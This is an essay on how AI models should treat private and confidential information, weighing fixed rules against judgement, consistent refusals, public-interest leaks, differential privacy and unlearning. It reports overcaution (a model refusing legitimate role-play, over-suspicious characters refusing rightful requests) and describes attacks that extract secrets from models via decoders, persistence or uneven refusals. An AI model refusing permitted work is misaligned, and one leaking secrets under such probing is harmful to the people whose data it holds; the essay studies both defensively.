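The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, bars them from giving out people's private or sensitive details, even those anyone could find on the web. OpenAI gave this rule its highest level of authority, so neither users nor businesses that build on the model can switch it off. A people-finding service, for example, could not override it to obtain home addresses.

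In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks how to contact the mayor of Toronto. The model should give the office phone number and email address, and OpenAI counts a refusal as a mistake. If the user then asks for the mayor's personal mobile number, the model should decline and offer to help through official channels. In another example, a user who says he wants to discuss a partnership asks for the home addresses, Social Security numbers and credit card details of everyone at a company. The model should leave these out, "even if they've leaked online", and suggest a better way to approach the company.

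This rule is fixed but requires some judgement, because under the Spec whether information is private depends partly on context. It covers the address and the clinic notes well, but not the process sheet, because it protects only people. The Spec has a separate rule on intellectual property, but the examples for that rule concern song lyrics and a paywalled news article.

OpenAI made an exception for material that users supply themselves. In its example, a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a table of names, class years and phone numbers. The model should comply because the user already has the information, so rearranging it adds very little risk. But the model must not fill in missing parts, or retrieve restricted content when the user gives only its title or web address. So if someone pastes in the first half of a clinic note, the model may translate that half but may not complete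 the note from memory.

That is a sensible line for absorbed information. The reasoning behind the exception is weaker for large leaks, because a blackmailer with ten thousand pages of stolen therapy notes gains a great deal from a model that can find the most embarrassing ones in minutes. The Spec separately forbids helping with illicit behaviour, but a blackmailer can ask for this help without revealing its purpose.

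OpenAI has since revised the Spec and published a reorganised version on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that it organised the guidance around five values so that models can use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty now includes being truthful about what the model knows, and care includes following relevant social and professional norms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new Spec similar to the previous one in philosophy and in practice, so the 2025 privacy rule is probably still a fair guide to what OpenAI wants. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and teach a model little about difficult cases.

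Anthropic relies more on judgement. Askell and colleagues accept that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to identify and make a model harder to manipulate. But they think rules can lead to bad results in situations nobody foresaw, and they worry that a model may also learn unintended lessons from them. A model trained to always recommend professional help, even when that didn't serve the person, might come to care more about protecting itself from blame than about helping. By the same reasoning, a model trained to refuse every question about a named person might become evasive in general.

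Anthropic still sees a place for rules where errors would do severe harm, where judgement may not be robust enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would encourage manipulation. All three conditions apply to a private woman's address, so Anthropic's criteria support a fixed rule in that case.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives another reason for explicit rules. A model rarely knows a user's full situation or what the user will do with an answer, so even a very intelligent model may lack the facts it needs to judge well. A published rule also helps people tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature". If OpenAI's model gave out the woman's address, she could point to the rule without having to argue about the context.

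### How well models judge context

In *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (November 2026), Ebead, Formanek and Leibo had language models play both sides of text conversations in which one character wanted private information from another. They varied whether the situation called for the information and whether the character asking was entitled to it. They illustrated the four combinations with a buyer's home address on an online marketplace.

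| Who asks for the address | Does the situation call for it? | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Another shopper, while they compare laptops | No | Withhold |
| A shopper who works for a courier firm, in the same discussion | No | Withhold |
| The retailer's marketing team, after a purchase | Yes, but a different team handles delivery | Withhold |
| The delivery team, after a purchase | Yes | Share |

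The main experiments used 36 scenarios, each run three times, split equally among home addresses, bank account numbers, and Social Security numbers or their foreign equivalents. When Gemini 2.5 Flash played both characters, the character who had the information always withheld it in conversations of the first kind and always shared it in those of the last kind. The model did worse in the third kind, where there was a real need but the wrong person was asking. In one scenario, a student who needed to give bank details to a course's billing office for a refund gave them to a fellow student who asked. Three other models made the same kind of mistake.

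Persistence also worked. In one conversation, a scammer posing as an immigration officer told a woman he needed her Social Security number to review her citizenship application. She responded soundly at first, asking for an official way to verify who he was. But she gave him the number after he said she could verify his identity only through a portal that required it, and warned that delay would threaten her immigration status.

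Giving the characters memories of checking requests carefully made them more suspicious. They shared less, but they sometimes kept refusing when the right person asked. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to play the parts at all, even in a scenario where a university worker needed a student's bank details to arrange a stipend.

These results are only a rough guide to how a chatbot would treat the woman. The characters were protecting their own information, which was in the prompt, whereas the chatbot would have absorbed a stranger's. All four models are also weaker than the best ones available now. But the design shows that judgement could improve on a flat refusal only when the right recipient asks. A real delivery team doesn't need a chatbot to tell it the woman's address, but the people injured by the product in the memo may have no other source for what the memo says.

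Judging context is even harder when each piece of information looks harmless. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that learns the date of a user's appointment in one session and a booking code in another. In a third, it sees a directory entry explaining that the code refers to a counselling programme at a particular clinic. Only the three sessions together reveal that the user is having counselling.

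The researchers invented 288 histories of this kind. They gave an assistant an ordinary task that didn't require the sensitive fact, and told it not to volunteer private facts that the task didn't need. They counted a case as a disclosure if at least two of three answers stated the whole fact. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, disclosed the fact in 22.9% of cases when it had the full history, and in 5.9% to 13.9% when one of six memory systems chose what to show it.

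The system with the lowest figure may have scored lowest simply because it retained less information. It gave the model all the necessary details in only 60.2% of trials. When it did, the model stated the whole fact in 13.8% of its answers, close to the 14.4% for the system with the highest figure.

The assistant in these tests got its information from earlier conversations, but a model might combine absorbed information in the same way, for instance to work out whose initials appear in a clinic note. A list of forbidden topics would not stop the model from learning or recalling the individual pieces of information. The model would have to check both the question and the answer it was about to give.

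Further training may also weaken a model's good judgement. Askell and colleagues report that training Claude in even narrow behaviour often has broad effects on the model. A business that fine-tunes a chatbot on thousands of obliging customer-service replies could unintentionally make it more willing to oblige a stalker. OpenAI likewise acknowledges that training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with its Spec. Developers therefore need to retest a model's judgement after any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can weaken a fixed rule too, but a rule is easier to retest, because a tester only has to ask for many private addresses and count the refusals.

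A fixed refusal is therefore the better disposition for private people's addresses and health records. The model still needs judgement in borderline cases, such as deciding whether a phone number belongs to a mayor's office or to the mayor personally.

### Refusing without lying or confirming

The wording of a model's refusal can mislead the user or reveal the secret. For example, an employer might ask whether a job candidate was a patient at the clinic. The table compares three possible replies.

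| Reply | If the model has absorbed her notes | If it has not |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know whether she was a patient." | False | True |
| "I can't share her records." | True, but confirms that she has records | Misleading, because it suggests that she has records |
| "I don't discuss whether private individuals have had therapy." | True | True |

Whether "I don't know" is false depends on what counts as knowing. The reply is false in any ordinary sense if the model would reliably produce the candidate's notes for anyone who found the right prompt, but close to the truth if it would produce the right diagnosis once in a thousand attempts, among hundreds of wrong ones. A model often can't tell which case applies, so the safest reply is one that is true in both.

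A lie can protect a patient, as when a receptionist tells a nosy caller "I've never heard of her." But if developers train a model to deny what it knows about patients, it may learn to deny other things as well, and millions of people need to rely on a chatbot when it says "I don't know," for instance when they ask whether two medicines are safe together. Askell and colleagues at Anthropic instead want Claude to be open about declining, but do not require it to give its reasons.

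A refusal such as "I can't share her records" can be evidence that the records exist. Suppose the employer already thinks there is a 20% chance that the candidate was a patient, perhaps because he once saw her near the clinic. Suppose also that the model has absorbed a record for every patient and for nobody else. It refuses 90% of the time when it has a record of the person and 10% of the time when it doesn't, and otherwise replies that it has no information.

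Imagine 1,000 candidates about whom an employer has the same 20% suspicion. Of these, 200 were patients, and the model refuses to discuss 180 of them. The other 800 were not, and it refuses to discuss 80 of them. So 180 of the 260 refusals concern patients, and a refusal raises the employer's suspicion from 20% to 69%:

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69

The other reply also almost tells the employer the answer, without disclosing anything in the notes. Only 20 of the 740 candidates about whom the model says it has no information were patients, so his suspicion that such a candidate was a patient drops to about 3%.

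A refusal multiplies the odds that the candidate was a patient by the ratio of the refusal rate for patients to the rate for everyone else, which here is 0.9/0.1, or 9. If the model refuses to discuss *any* private person's therapy, the two rates are equal, the odds are multiplied by 1, and the employer's suspicion stays at 20%. The rates don't have to be 100%, as long as they are equal. A small difference does little harm, since rates of 90% and 85% would raise his suspicion only to 21%.

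The decision to refuse must therefore depend on the question, not on what the model has memorized. Developers would have to train the model to refuse in the same way about patients, people who have never had therapy and people who don't exist. Otherwise a suspicious employer could ask about an employee and then an invented name, and compare the replies. The refusals should also match in wording, length and speed.

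Some existing filters would fail this test. Gemini 2.5 Pro returned an empty answer with a notice naming the book it had been about to reproduce, which confirmed that the model could reproduce the book. A similar filter on the clinic notes would confirm who the patients were.

US government agencies use a comparable reply, known as a Glomar response, which goes back to *Phillippi v CIA* (1976). The journalist Harriet Phillippi had asked the CIA for records of its attempts to discourage news organisations from reporting on the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship it had used to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. The CIA would neither confirm nor deny that it had such records, because it considered their existence secret. The federal appeals court in Washington accepted that an agency could answer this way, but required the CIA to explain its position publicly in as much detail as it could.

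A Glomar response is honest because the agency openly withholds something and says nothing false. It works only if the agency gives it consistently. An agency that denied having records whenever it had none, and refused to comment the rest of the time, would give itself away just as the model does in the example.

The requirement to explain publicly is also worth borrowing. A developer can publish the categories its model refuses to discuss, and its reasons, without revealing anything about a particular patient. The developer should not use the model's refusal to turn away a patient who asks about her own information. The model can't check who she is, but the developer can, and data protection law may require the developer to tell her what it holds about her.

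A model should word its reasons for refusing as carefully as the refusal itself, because a reason can confirm that a record exists. "That document was stolen" confirms this because it applies only to one record, whereas "I don't share people's medical histories" applies to everyone.

One of the 2025 Model Spec's openness rules could cause this problem. If a country's law requires a model to omit something the Spec would otherwise allow, OpenAI wants the model to tell the user what type of information is missing and why. This is a good safeguard against hidden censorship. But if a court ordered the developer to block the process sheet, and the notice appeared only when someone asked about that reaction, rivals would know that the model had a recipe worth protecting. The developer could avoid this by refusing all requests for named firms' unpublished recipes and giving the same notice every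 time.

### Why non-use is harder than silence

The clinic can check whether an answer discloses a patient's notes by reading it. To find out whether the notes influenced the answer, it would have to know what the model would have said if they had been different. More exactly, a model does not use a secret when answering a question if the probability of each possible answer stays the same whatever the secret is:

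P(answer | question, secret = *s*) = P(answer | question, secret = *t*), for every *s* and *t*

A model can keep silent about the secret and still fail this test badly. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues showed this with eight commercial models in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026). They put a random number in the prompt, told the model never to reveal it, and then made harmless requests, such as for a list of numbers of the same length. They repeated this with 1,000 secrets for each model and number length, and trained a smaller model, the decoder, to work out the secret from the replies.

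All eight models refused every direct request for the number. Yet in the best conditions for the attacker, the decoder recovered every two-digit secret in the test set from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also recovered 82% of the four-digit secrets from Claude Opus 4.6, where a random guess would be right once in 10,000 tries. With eight-digit secrets, it got 41% of the digits right for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 10% expected from guessing. Two models leaked nothing about secrets of four digits or more, and open-ended requests drew almost nothing from any model.

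The researchers attribute this to models avoiding the number they are protecting. Suppose a model has to keep the number 47 secret and someone asks it for thousands of random two-digit numbers. About one in a hundred should be 47, so if 47 never appears, its absence reveals the secret. The decoder could not recover other numbers in the prompt that the model had not been told to protect.

More emphatic instructions could make the number easier to recover. The decoder did no better than guessing when Claude Opus 4.6 had a one-line instruction to keep the number private, but it got 64% of the digits right when the model had a long, forceful policy. Gemini 3.1 Pro avoided its number whatever the wording.

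In a second experiment, closer to the case of the clinic notes, Fairoze and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 15 randomly selected facts about an invented user, such as health conditions and financial events, and assigned it routine writing tasks. They then used a decoder to predict from the text whether a particular fact had been in the prompt. The decoder's answer was yes 64% of the time when the fact was there and 32% of the time when it was not. For an ordinary AI judge, which looked for facts that the text repeated, the rates were 8% and 2%.

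So facts can leave traces in text that never mentions them. But the decoder was often wrong, and the experiment covered only one invented person. It also didn't measure whether a former patient would rank lower on an employer's shortlist, which would matter much more to the patient than a faint trace in the style of a letter.

These attacks apply only partly to absorbed information. The researchers could train their decoder because they could change the secret in the prompt as often as they liked. To do the same with the process sheet, a rival firm would have to train a large model repeatedly, with a different temperature on the sheet each time. A secret in the weights also doesn't usually come with an instruction to protect it, and that instruction seems to have caused most of the leakage in the experiments.

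A developer can expose a secret by trying to suppress it. Suppose the chemical firm complains, and the developer trains the model never to mention the firm's temperature range. Before the change, one in ten of the model's lists of suggested temperatures for the reaction included that range. A rival firm now asks for 50 lists and never sees it. Without the change, the probability of that would be 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, so the rival can infer where to look from the missing range. Adding the range to a hidden list of forbidden topics in every prompt would be no better, because that would put the secret in the prompt, and Fairoze and colleagues recovered secrets of that kind.

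A model that avoids suggesting something because it is secret is therefore still using the secret. A model that didn't use the process sheet would suggest the firm's range as often as a model that had never seen the sheet. A competent chemist might suggest that range without the sheet, so the model sometimes would too, and this would look like a leak.

Non-use can also conflict with honesty. Suppose an engineer asks for the best temperature, and the model recalls the firm's range but recommends a worse one to avoid using the secret. If it presents this as its best advice, it deceives the engineer. It could instead give a range from published research, say where the range comes from, and suggest testing around it. That is honest and still useful, but it requires the model to tell apart what it learned from published research and from the sheet, which present models mostly can't do.

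Fairoze and colleagues suggest that a defence would have to make a model's answers roughly independent of the secret, and that training could achieve this when the possible secrets form a small, well-defined set. They don't know how to do this for secrets in ordinary language. Removing the information in the process sheet may therefore be more realistic than training the model to ignore it.

The clinic notes offer a better opportunity in one respect, because they can affect a hiring recommendation only if the model connects them with the candidate. A developer could train the model on pairs of job applications that are identical except for the name, which is a real person's in one and invented in the other, and reward it for ranking them equally. The model would then learn to judge applicants by their applications, and the developer would not need to know which of them had been patients.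 Employers would lose whatever the model knew about an applicant's public achievements, but the applicant can include those in the application. If the application contained enough other details to identify the applicant, the developer would have to vary those as well.

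## When the public interest outweighs the confidence

Withholding confidential information works well for the address and the clinic notes. The memo is a harder case because the people the firm injured have a good reason to want it known. Suppose the product is a portable heater, and the memo shows that the firm knew its casing was burning children. If someone asks a chatbot what the firm knew, the model could reveal the memo, discuss only what others have already published about it, or refuse to discuss it.

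Refusing altogether is the worst of these options, because a model that wouldn't discuss a widely reported scandal would be of little use to anyone but the firm. It is harder to decide whether a model should reveal a memo that nobody has reported.

### Legal grounds for breaking a confidence

English judges have long accepted that the public interest can justify breaking a confidence. The case most like that of the memo is *Lion Laboratories Ltd v Evans* (1985). Lion made a breathalyser that the police used on drivers. Two former employees gave the press four internal documents suggesting that the device had faults, which could have led to wrongful convictions. Lion got an injunction against publication, but the Court of Appeal lifted it, even though the employees had taken the documents unlawfully. Lord Justice Griffiths saw no reason to limit the defence to cases where the owner of the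 secret had done wrong. Someone who published the memo would therefore not have to prove that the heater firm had broken the law.

The public's wish to read a confidential document isn't enough to justify disclosing it. In *HRH Prince of Wales v Associated Newspapers* (2006), a newspaper had published extracts from Prince Charles's private journal, which an employee had leaked. The Court of Appeal asked whether it was in the public interest to breach the duty of confidence, and the newspaper lost. In an example the judges gave, a typist sells a newspaper the budget speech before the minister delivers it, and the budget's importance to everyone doesn't justify the leak.

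The defence also depends on who receives the information and how good the evidence is. In *Spycatcher*, Lord Goff said in the House of Lords that telling the media may be unnecessary if a more limited disclosure would do. He added that an allegation of wrongdoing justifies disclosure only if it still looks credible, and its source reliable, after the person disclosing it has investigated as far as they reasonably can. For the heater, the right recipient might be the product safety regulator. A chatbot that recites the memo to anyone who asks discloses it to the general public without investigating the allegation.

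Article 5 of the EU trade secrets directive requires courts to dismiss a claim against someone who was exercising freedom of expression, or who revealed misconduct "for the purpose of protecting the general public interest". WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, lists a further exception for protecting a legitimate interest that EU or national law recognises. According to Abazi (2016), the European Commission showed little regard for whistleblowers in its first draft of the directive, and the European Parliament pressed for stronger exceptions.

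A journalist who prints the memo to warn parents clearly has the purpose that the misconduct exception requires, but a developer whose model reproduces the memo because a crawler happened to copy the page does not. The developer could still try to rely on freedom of expression.

US whistleblower immunity is narrower. The statute, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §1833*, protects an individual from trade secret liability for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or an attorney, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not excuse breaking into a system to get the material, under a further clause that Lexaris reproduces. It could protect an employee who took the memo to a regulator because she suspected a crime, but it would not protect a developer whose chatbot showed the memo to the public.

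All these rules *permit* disclosure, but *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976) can require a therapist to act. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar killed Tatiana Tarasoff. Her parents alleged, according to Justice Tobriner's opinion, that Poddar had told his psychologist two months earlier that he intended to kill her. The campus police briefly detained him and let him go, and nobody warned the family. The Supreme Court of California held that a therapist who concludes, or should conclude, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. This may mean warning the person or calling the police. Many observers thought other states were unlikely to follow the decision, but many states adopted some version of it (Buckner and Firestone, *Where the Public Peril Begins*, 2000).

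Suppose one of the clinic notes records a patient's threat against a neighbour. *Tarasoff* gives the therapist a reason to act, because she has met the patient and can judge how serious he is. A model that absorbed the note years later can't tell whether he meant it, whether he is still dangerous, or whether the threat is its own invention. The duty to warn should stay with the clinic. One difference with the memo is that the heater endangers every owner for as long as it is in use.

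*Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), a US Supreme Court case, concerned people who pass on what someone else obtained illegally. During a pay dispute at a Pennsylvania school, an unknown person recorded a phone call between two teachers' union officials. One of them talked about going to school board members' homes "to blow off their front porches". The head of a local taxpayers' group found the tape in his mailbox and gave it to Frederick Vopper, a radio commentator, who played it on air. The officials sued under laws that forbid disclosing a call if one has reason to know it was intercepted illegally.

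The Court ruled six to three that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covered the broadcasters, because they had played no part in the interception, they had obtained the tape lawfully, and the subject was of public concern. A developer that scraped the memo from an ordinary web page could say the same. But the Court left open whether its reasoning covers trade secrets or purely private matters, and two of the six judges joined on narrow grounds, stressing that the call had raised a threat of physical harm. The memo also concerns physical harm, so the developer would have a reasonable chance of defending its disclosure even on their view, but not disclosure of the address or the clinic notes.

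Chief Justice Rehnquist, dissenting, argued that because eavesdroppers are hard to catch, a ban on disclosure is needed to discourage them. He also argued that people will speak less freely without such a ban. Similarly, if hackers knew that chatbots would repeat whatever they posted, they would have another reason to post it.

*Bartnicki* protects broadcasters from being punished for playing such a tape, but editors still have to decide for themselves whether they should play it.

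### How newsrooms decide about hacked material

In 2016 Russian hackers stole emails from John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, and WikiLeaks published them. Bauder (2024), in *Why The New York Times, Washington Post, and Politico won’t print leaked*, recalls that news organisations covered the emails avidly, including Podesta's advice on making risotto. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who wrote a book about the hack, told Bauder that some outlets misrepresented the material as more damaging to Clinton than it was.

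Editors were more cautious in 2024. Someone calling himself Robert sent Politico, *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* internal documents from Donald Trump's campaign, including a 271-page file on J. D. Vance's weaknesses as a running mate. Politico and the *Post* each confirmed with two people that the documents were authentic. Robert would not say how he got them, and the campaign blamed Iranian hackers. All three outlets reported the apparent hack and described the documents only in broad terms.

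Their reasons were specific to these documents. Politico judged that questions about the file's origin were more newsworthy than its contents. The Anchorage Daily News (2024) quotes Matt Murray, the *Post*'s executive editor, as saying the file "didn't seem fresh or new enough", since it largely compiled public records and Vance's past statements. Murray also said the *Post* had no blanket policy against hacked material. A memo about a dangerous heater would be new and important, so the same editors might well have printed it.

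The Bulwark criticized the decision, arguing that newspapers should run stories that are true and newsworthy. Jesse Eisinger, an editor at ProPublica, told Bauder that the outlets had "overlearned the lesson of 2016", because the file could have shown which of Vance's statements worried the campaign most. Caution had also proved mistaken in 2020, when many outlets avoided the emails on Hunter Biden's laptop because they feared the emails had been hacked. The *Post* later authenticated many of them and found no evidence of hacking.

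Both sides in this argument assume that a journalist has checked the documents. A model answering from memory can't do several things that an editor can:

- *Authenticate the document.* Reporters can ask people who would know whether it is real. A model may not be able to tell a memo it remembers from one it is making up.
- *Seek comment.* The heater firm might reply that the memo was a draft, or that it recalled the heaters a week later.
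- *Redact bystanders.* The memo may name burned children or the junior engineer who tested the casing. An editor can remove the names once, for every reader. A model can omit them from one answer, but the next user may coax them out.
- *Answer for the decision.* Readers can complain to an editor, and the firm can sue the newspaper. When a chatbot recites a memo, probably nobody at the developer has decided to publish it.

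Authentication matters most, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose users ask a model about 1,010 firms, 10 of which each wrote an incriminating memo that the model absorbed. The model reproduces 8 of those memos and invents one for 5% of the other 1,000 firms, so users see accusations against 50 innocent firms. Only 8 of the 58 memos it produces, or about 14%, are real.

### The "not the first source" rule

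This suggests a simple rule: a model should never be the first source of a leak, but it may discuss what reputable outlets have reported. The argument for it is:

1. Nobody should publish a leaked document without checking it and being answerable for the result.
2. A model answering from memory can't do either.
3. So a model should not be the first to publish a leak.
4. Once a reputable outlet has done this work, a model that accurately repeats the report, and names the outlet, informs people at little extra risk.

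To follow the rule, the model has to establish what outlets have reported. Its memory is unreliable for this, because it may not be able to identify whether a detail came from the memo or a newspaper. It's safer for the model to search the web when someone asks and rely only on the reports it finds. The table shows what it would then do.

| Request | If nobody has reported the memo | If a newspaper has reported it |
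|---|---|---|
| "What did the firm know?" | Gives the public record and says that it doesn't pass on unpublished internal documents | Summarises the report, with the firm's response |
| "Quote the whole memo." | Declines in the same words, whether or not it has absorbed a memo | Quotes only what the newspaper printed |
| "Summarise this copy I have." | Summarises it, and says that it can't confirm it is genuine | The same, and compares it with the report |

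The last row follows the exception in OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec for material that users supply. A journalist who has obtained the memo can therefore get help with it.

The fourth step in the argument needs a limit, because some published details still shouldn't be repeated. In September 2024 the journalist Ken Klippenstein published the Vance file in his newsletter. The social network X suspended his account, saying the file showed Vance's home addresses and most of his Social Security number. A model can discuss what the campaign thought of Vance, but it should leave out the addresses. Reputable outlets can also get a leak wrong, as the 2016 coverage shows, so the model should name the outlet and look for corrections.

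### Objections to the rule

One fair objection is that the rule favours the powerful. The heater firm can afford lawyers who frighten newspapers away from the story, while a family with a burned child may not know that a memo exists. But powerful people could also easily exploit a model without the rule. A rival company could post a forged memo where crawlers would find it, and the model might later present it as fact. Jamieson worried about the Vance file for a similar reason, since editors could not be sure who was using them.

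The developer can also report the danger to the safety regulator, which the model can't do for the family. If the heater firm writes to ask the developer to block the memo, the letter is good evidence that the memo is genuine, and the developer then has notice of the danger as well as of the confidence. It should keep the memo out of the model's answers but send what it knows to the regulator, because blocking the memo and telling nobody would make it part of the cover-up. Reporting to the regulator is the kind of limited disclosure Lord Goff had in mind.

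The model should not contact the regulator on its own initiative. In one of OpenAI's examples, a frightened user reports a stranger outside the house, and OpenAI says the model would be "overstepping" if it called the police itself. OpenAI also says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, and that it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. If the figures above are roughly right, a model that reported every incriminating memo it seemed to remember would send regulators mostly made-up material.

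A second objection is that the rule makes what people may know depend on press attention. Editors turn down true stories because they are dull or local, and some countries have no free press. The best reply is to define "reputable" by whether someone accountable has checked the information, not by how famous the outlet is. Court judgments, regulators' notices, published research and a careful local paper should all count. Even then, some true and important memos will stay unreported, and the model will not help people read them. That is a reason to give regulators and journalists, who can check such documents, better ways to find them.

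The third objection is the most serious. A father who asks whether he can leave the heater on in his daughter's bedroom tonight can't wait for a newspaper to investigate.

### Warning people without revealing the document

The father needs to know that the casing may get hot enough to burn a child and what to do about it, but he doesn't need the memo. The model can tell him this *safety fact* without quoting the document or mentioning what the firm knew. OpenAI's Spec supports this, because it says models should try to prevent imminent physical harm and commits the company to giving people easy access to "trustworthy safety-critical information".

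Much of the advice doesn't depend on confidential information. Any sensible adviser would tell him to keep a heater away from a child's bed, check whether the casing gets too hot to touch, and look for a recall. If the AI model also seems to recall a specific danger, it can tell him that this type of heater may overheat, that it can't confirm this, and that he should stop using the heater until he has checked with the regulator. It should not invent a public source for the warning.

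This discloses something the firm wanted to keep secret. But the firm has very little legitimate interest in hiding a danger from the people it threatens, and English and US law both give weight to public safety.

It may seem inconsistent to warn the father on evidence too weak to accuse the firm, but mistakes of the two kinds have very different costs. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *H* the harm that a warning would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of a false alarm. A warning is worth giving if

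*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

If *p* is only 14%, as it was for the memos in the earlier example, the warning is worthwhile when *H* is more than about six times *C*. A serious burn is far more than six times as bad as a night with an extra blanket. Accusing the firm of knowingly burning children is harder to justify, because the accusation would be false most of the time and would greatly harm an innocent firm.

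False alarms can also do harm. If the product were a heart medicine, a patient who stopped taking it because of a memo the model had invented could die. In that case, the model should tell the patient not to stop suddenly and to ask a doctor or pharmacist that day about the possible problem. If a model warned people about every product they asked about, they would soon ignore its warnings.

The same separation works for the process sheet. If the sheet shows that the chemical firm's product gives off a toxic gas when mixed with bleach, the model can warn a cleaner about the gas without giving the recipe.

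Some people need the document itself. A mother who sues the heater firm may have to prove what it knew and when, and a general warning won't help her do that. But a chatbot's recollection of the document would be poor evidence. Her lawyer can ask a court to order the firm to hand over the original, and can then question the firm about it under oath.

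## Removing the information: filtering, private training and unlearning

Developers don't have to train a model to withhold clinic notes it never learned. They can try to keep such information out before training, by filtering the data, or during training, by limiting how much any one document can change the weights. After training, they can try to remove it, which researchers call *unlearning*.

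### Filtering and duplicates

Filtering is easiest when the developer knows what to look for, as it does once the chemical firm has sent in the process sheet. Leaving the sheet out of the training data barely reduces the next model's ability in chemistry, since it is one recipe among trillions of tokens. But filtering doesn't change the model already on sale, and it doesn't help third parties who never contact the developer.

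Even a good filter can miss information that has been copied many times. Suppose the shop's stolen database is on 50 websites, and a filter has a 99% chance of catching each copy. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one copy gets through is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%.

Models memorise text more readily the more often it appears in their training data, so developers also remove duplicates. A program finds exact copies by computing a short code, or *hash*, from each document, and keeps only one document per code. It finds near-copies by comparing the short runs of words that documents share. Both methods can miss repeats of the woman's address, because one site may post the database as a single table and another may split it into a page for each town, so the documents look different even though her line is the same. Removing duplicates also leaves one copy of everything,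 including the clinic notes.

Developers repeat some documents on purpose. When Google trained VaultGemma, it sampled some sources more heavily than others because they differed in quality, and a single document could appear up to seven times (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025, *VaultGemma*).

### Training with differential privacy

Google trained VaultGemma with *differential privacy*, a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect the result of a computation. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) gives the definition:

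Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here *M* is the training procedure, *D* is a dataset, and *D′* is the same dataset without one record, such as the woman's. *S* is any set of possible results, for example all the models that would give her address within a thousand attempts. Training involves random choices, so each set of results has a probability. The inequality means that including her record can multiply that probability by at most e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance, δ.

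If ε and δ were both zero, her record would make no difference at all. But neither would anyone else's, so the model would learn nothing. Developers therefore choose a small ε above zero and train like this:

1. For each example in a batch, compute the change to the weights that this example alone would cause.
2. Shrink any change that is larger than a fixed limit.
3. Combine the changes and add random noise.
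4. Update the weights with the noisy result.

Private training limits how much any one example can influence the model, and adds noise to hide the influence that remains. A lower limit or more noise gives stronger privacy but can make the model worse, as *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) explains.

VaultGemma's ε is at most 2, so the factor e^ε is at most about 7.4. Suppose a model trained without the woman's record would have a one-in-a-million chance of giving her address within a thousand attempts. With her record, the chance would be at most about 7.4 in a million, however cleverly someone worded the prompts. This limit would still hold after later fine-tuning, as long as the new data didn't contain her address, so it provides much stronger assurance than a developer's pre-release test.

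Sinha and colleagues also tested VaultGemma on about a million passages from its training data, using the usual method of prompting the model with 50 tokens and checking whether it produced the next 50. It reproduced none of the passages, even approximately, whereas every Gemma model trained without differential privacy had memorised a detectable amount.

Private training makes a model much less capable. VaultGemma scored 11.2 on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 39.8 for an ordinary Gemma model of about the same size. Sinha and colleagues judge it about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. Some loss is unavoidable because private training makes it hard for a model to learn anything that appears in only one document, whether that is a patient's diagnosis or the year a village church was built.

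Developers can use less computation by pre-training normally and applying differential privacy only during fine-tuning. This can protect the files a hospital uses to fine-tune a chatbot, but not what the model absorbed earlier. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) compared this option with other methods on data that included hospital discharge summaries, and none of them stopped the leaks entirely. Differential privacy gave the strongest protection for a model with 1 billion weights, while training on preferred answers worked better for a larger one.

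Differential privacy gives weak protection to secrets that are repeated in the training data. It limits the factor by which training on a record can raise the chance that the model reveals a secret, such as an address. VaultGemma's guarantee applies to one sequence of 1,024 tokens at a time, and each repeat counts as a separate record. With *k* copies, the factor grows from e^ε to e^(kε). Three copies raise it from 7.4 to about 400, and seven raise it to about 1.2 million, which is too high to put a useful limit on a chance that started at one in a million. The model may still never reveal the address, but the guarantee no longer proves that it is unlikely to.

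If a therapist wrote 30 notes that all mention a patient's diagnosis, private training gives the diagnosis very little protection, even if nobody copied the notes, because the guarantee covers each passage separately. The developer could treat everything about the patient as a single record, but it would first have to find all of that text, and could then delete it instead.

Differential privacy protects text based on how rare it is, regardless of whether it is confidential. It lets a model learn what a hundred newspapers have reported about the memo, which seems right, but it also lets a model learn from a stolen database that criminals have reposted a hundred times.

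### How unlearning works

The ideal way to remove information already in the weights is to retrain the model from scratch without it. Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, call this the gold standard, but nobody could afford to do it for every complaint. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, cite a training cost of more than $100 million for GPT-4. Unlearning methods instead try to adjust the existing model so that it behaves like a retrained one.

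The developer starts with a *forget set*, such as the clinic notes, and usually a *retain set*, a sample of other text on which the model should behave as before. The simplest method, *gradient ascent*, runs training backwards on the forget set:

1. Show the model a passage from the forget set and measure how probable it finds each correct next token.
2. Adjust the weights to make those tokens slightly less probable.
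3. Show it text from the retain set, and adjust the weights to keep its behaviour there close to the original.
4. Repeat.

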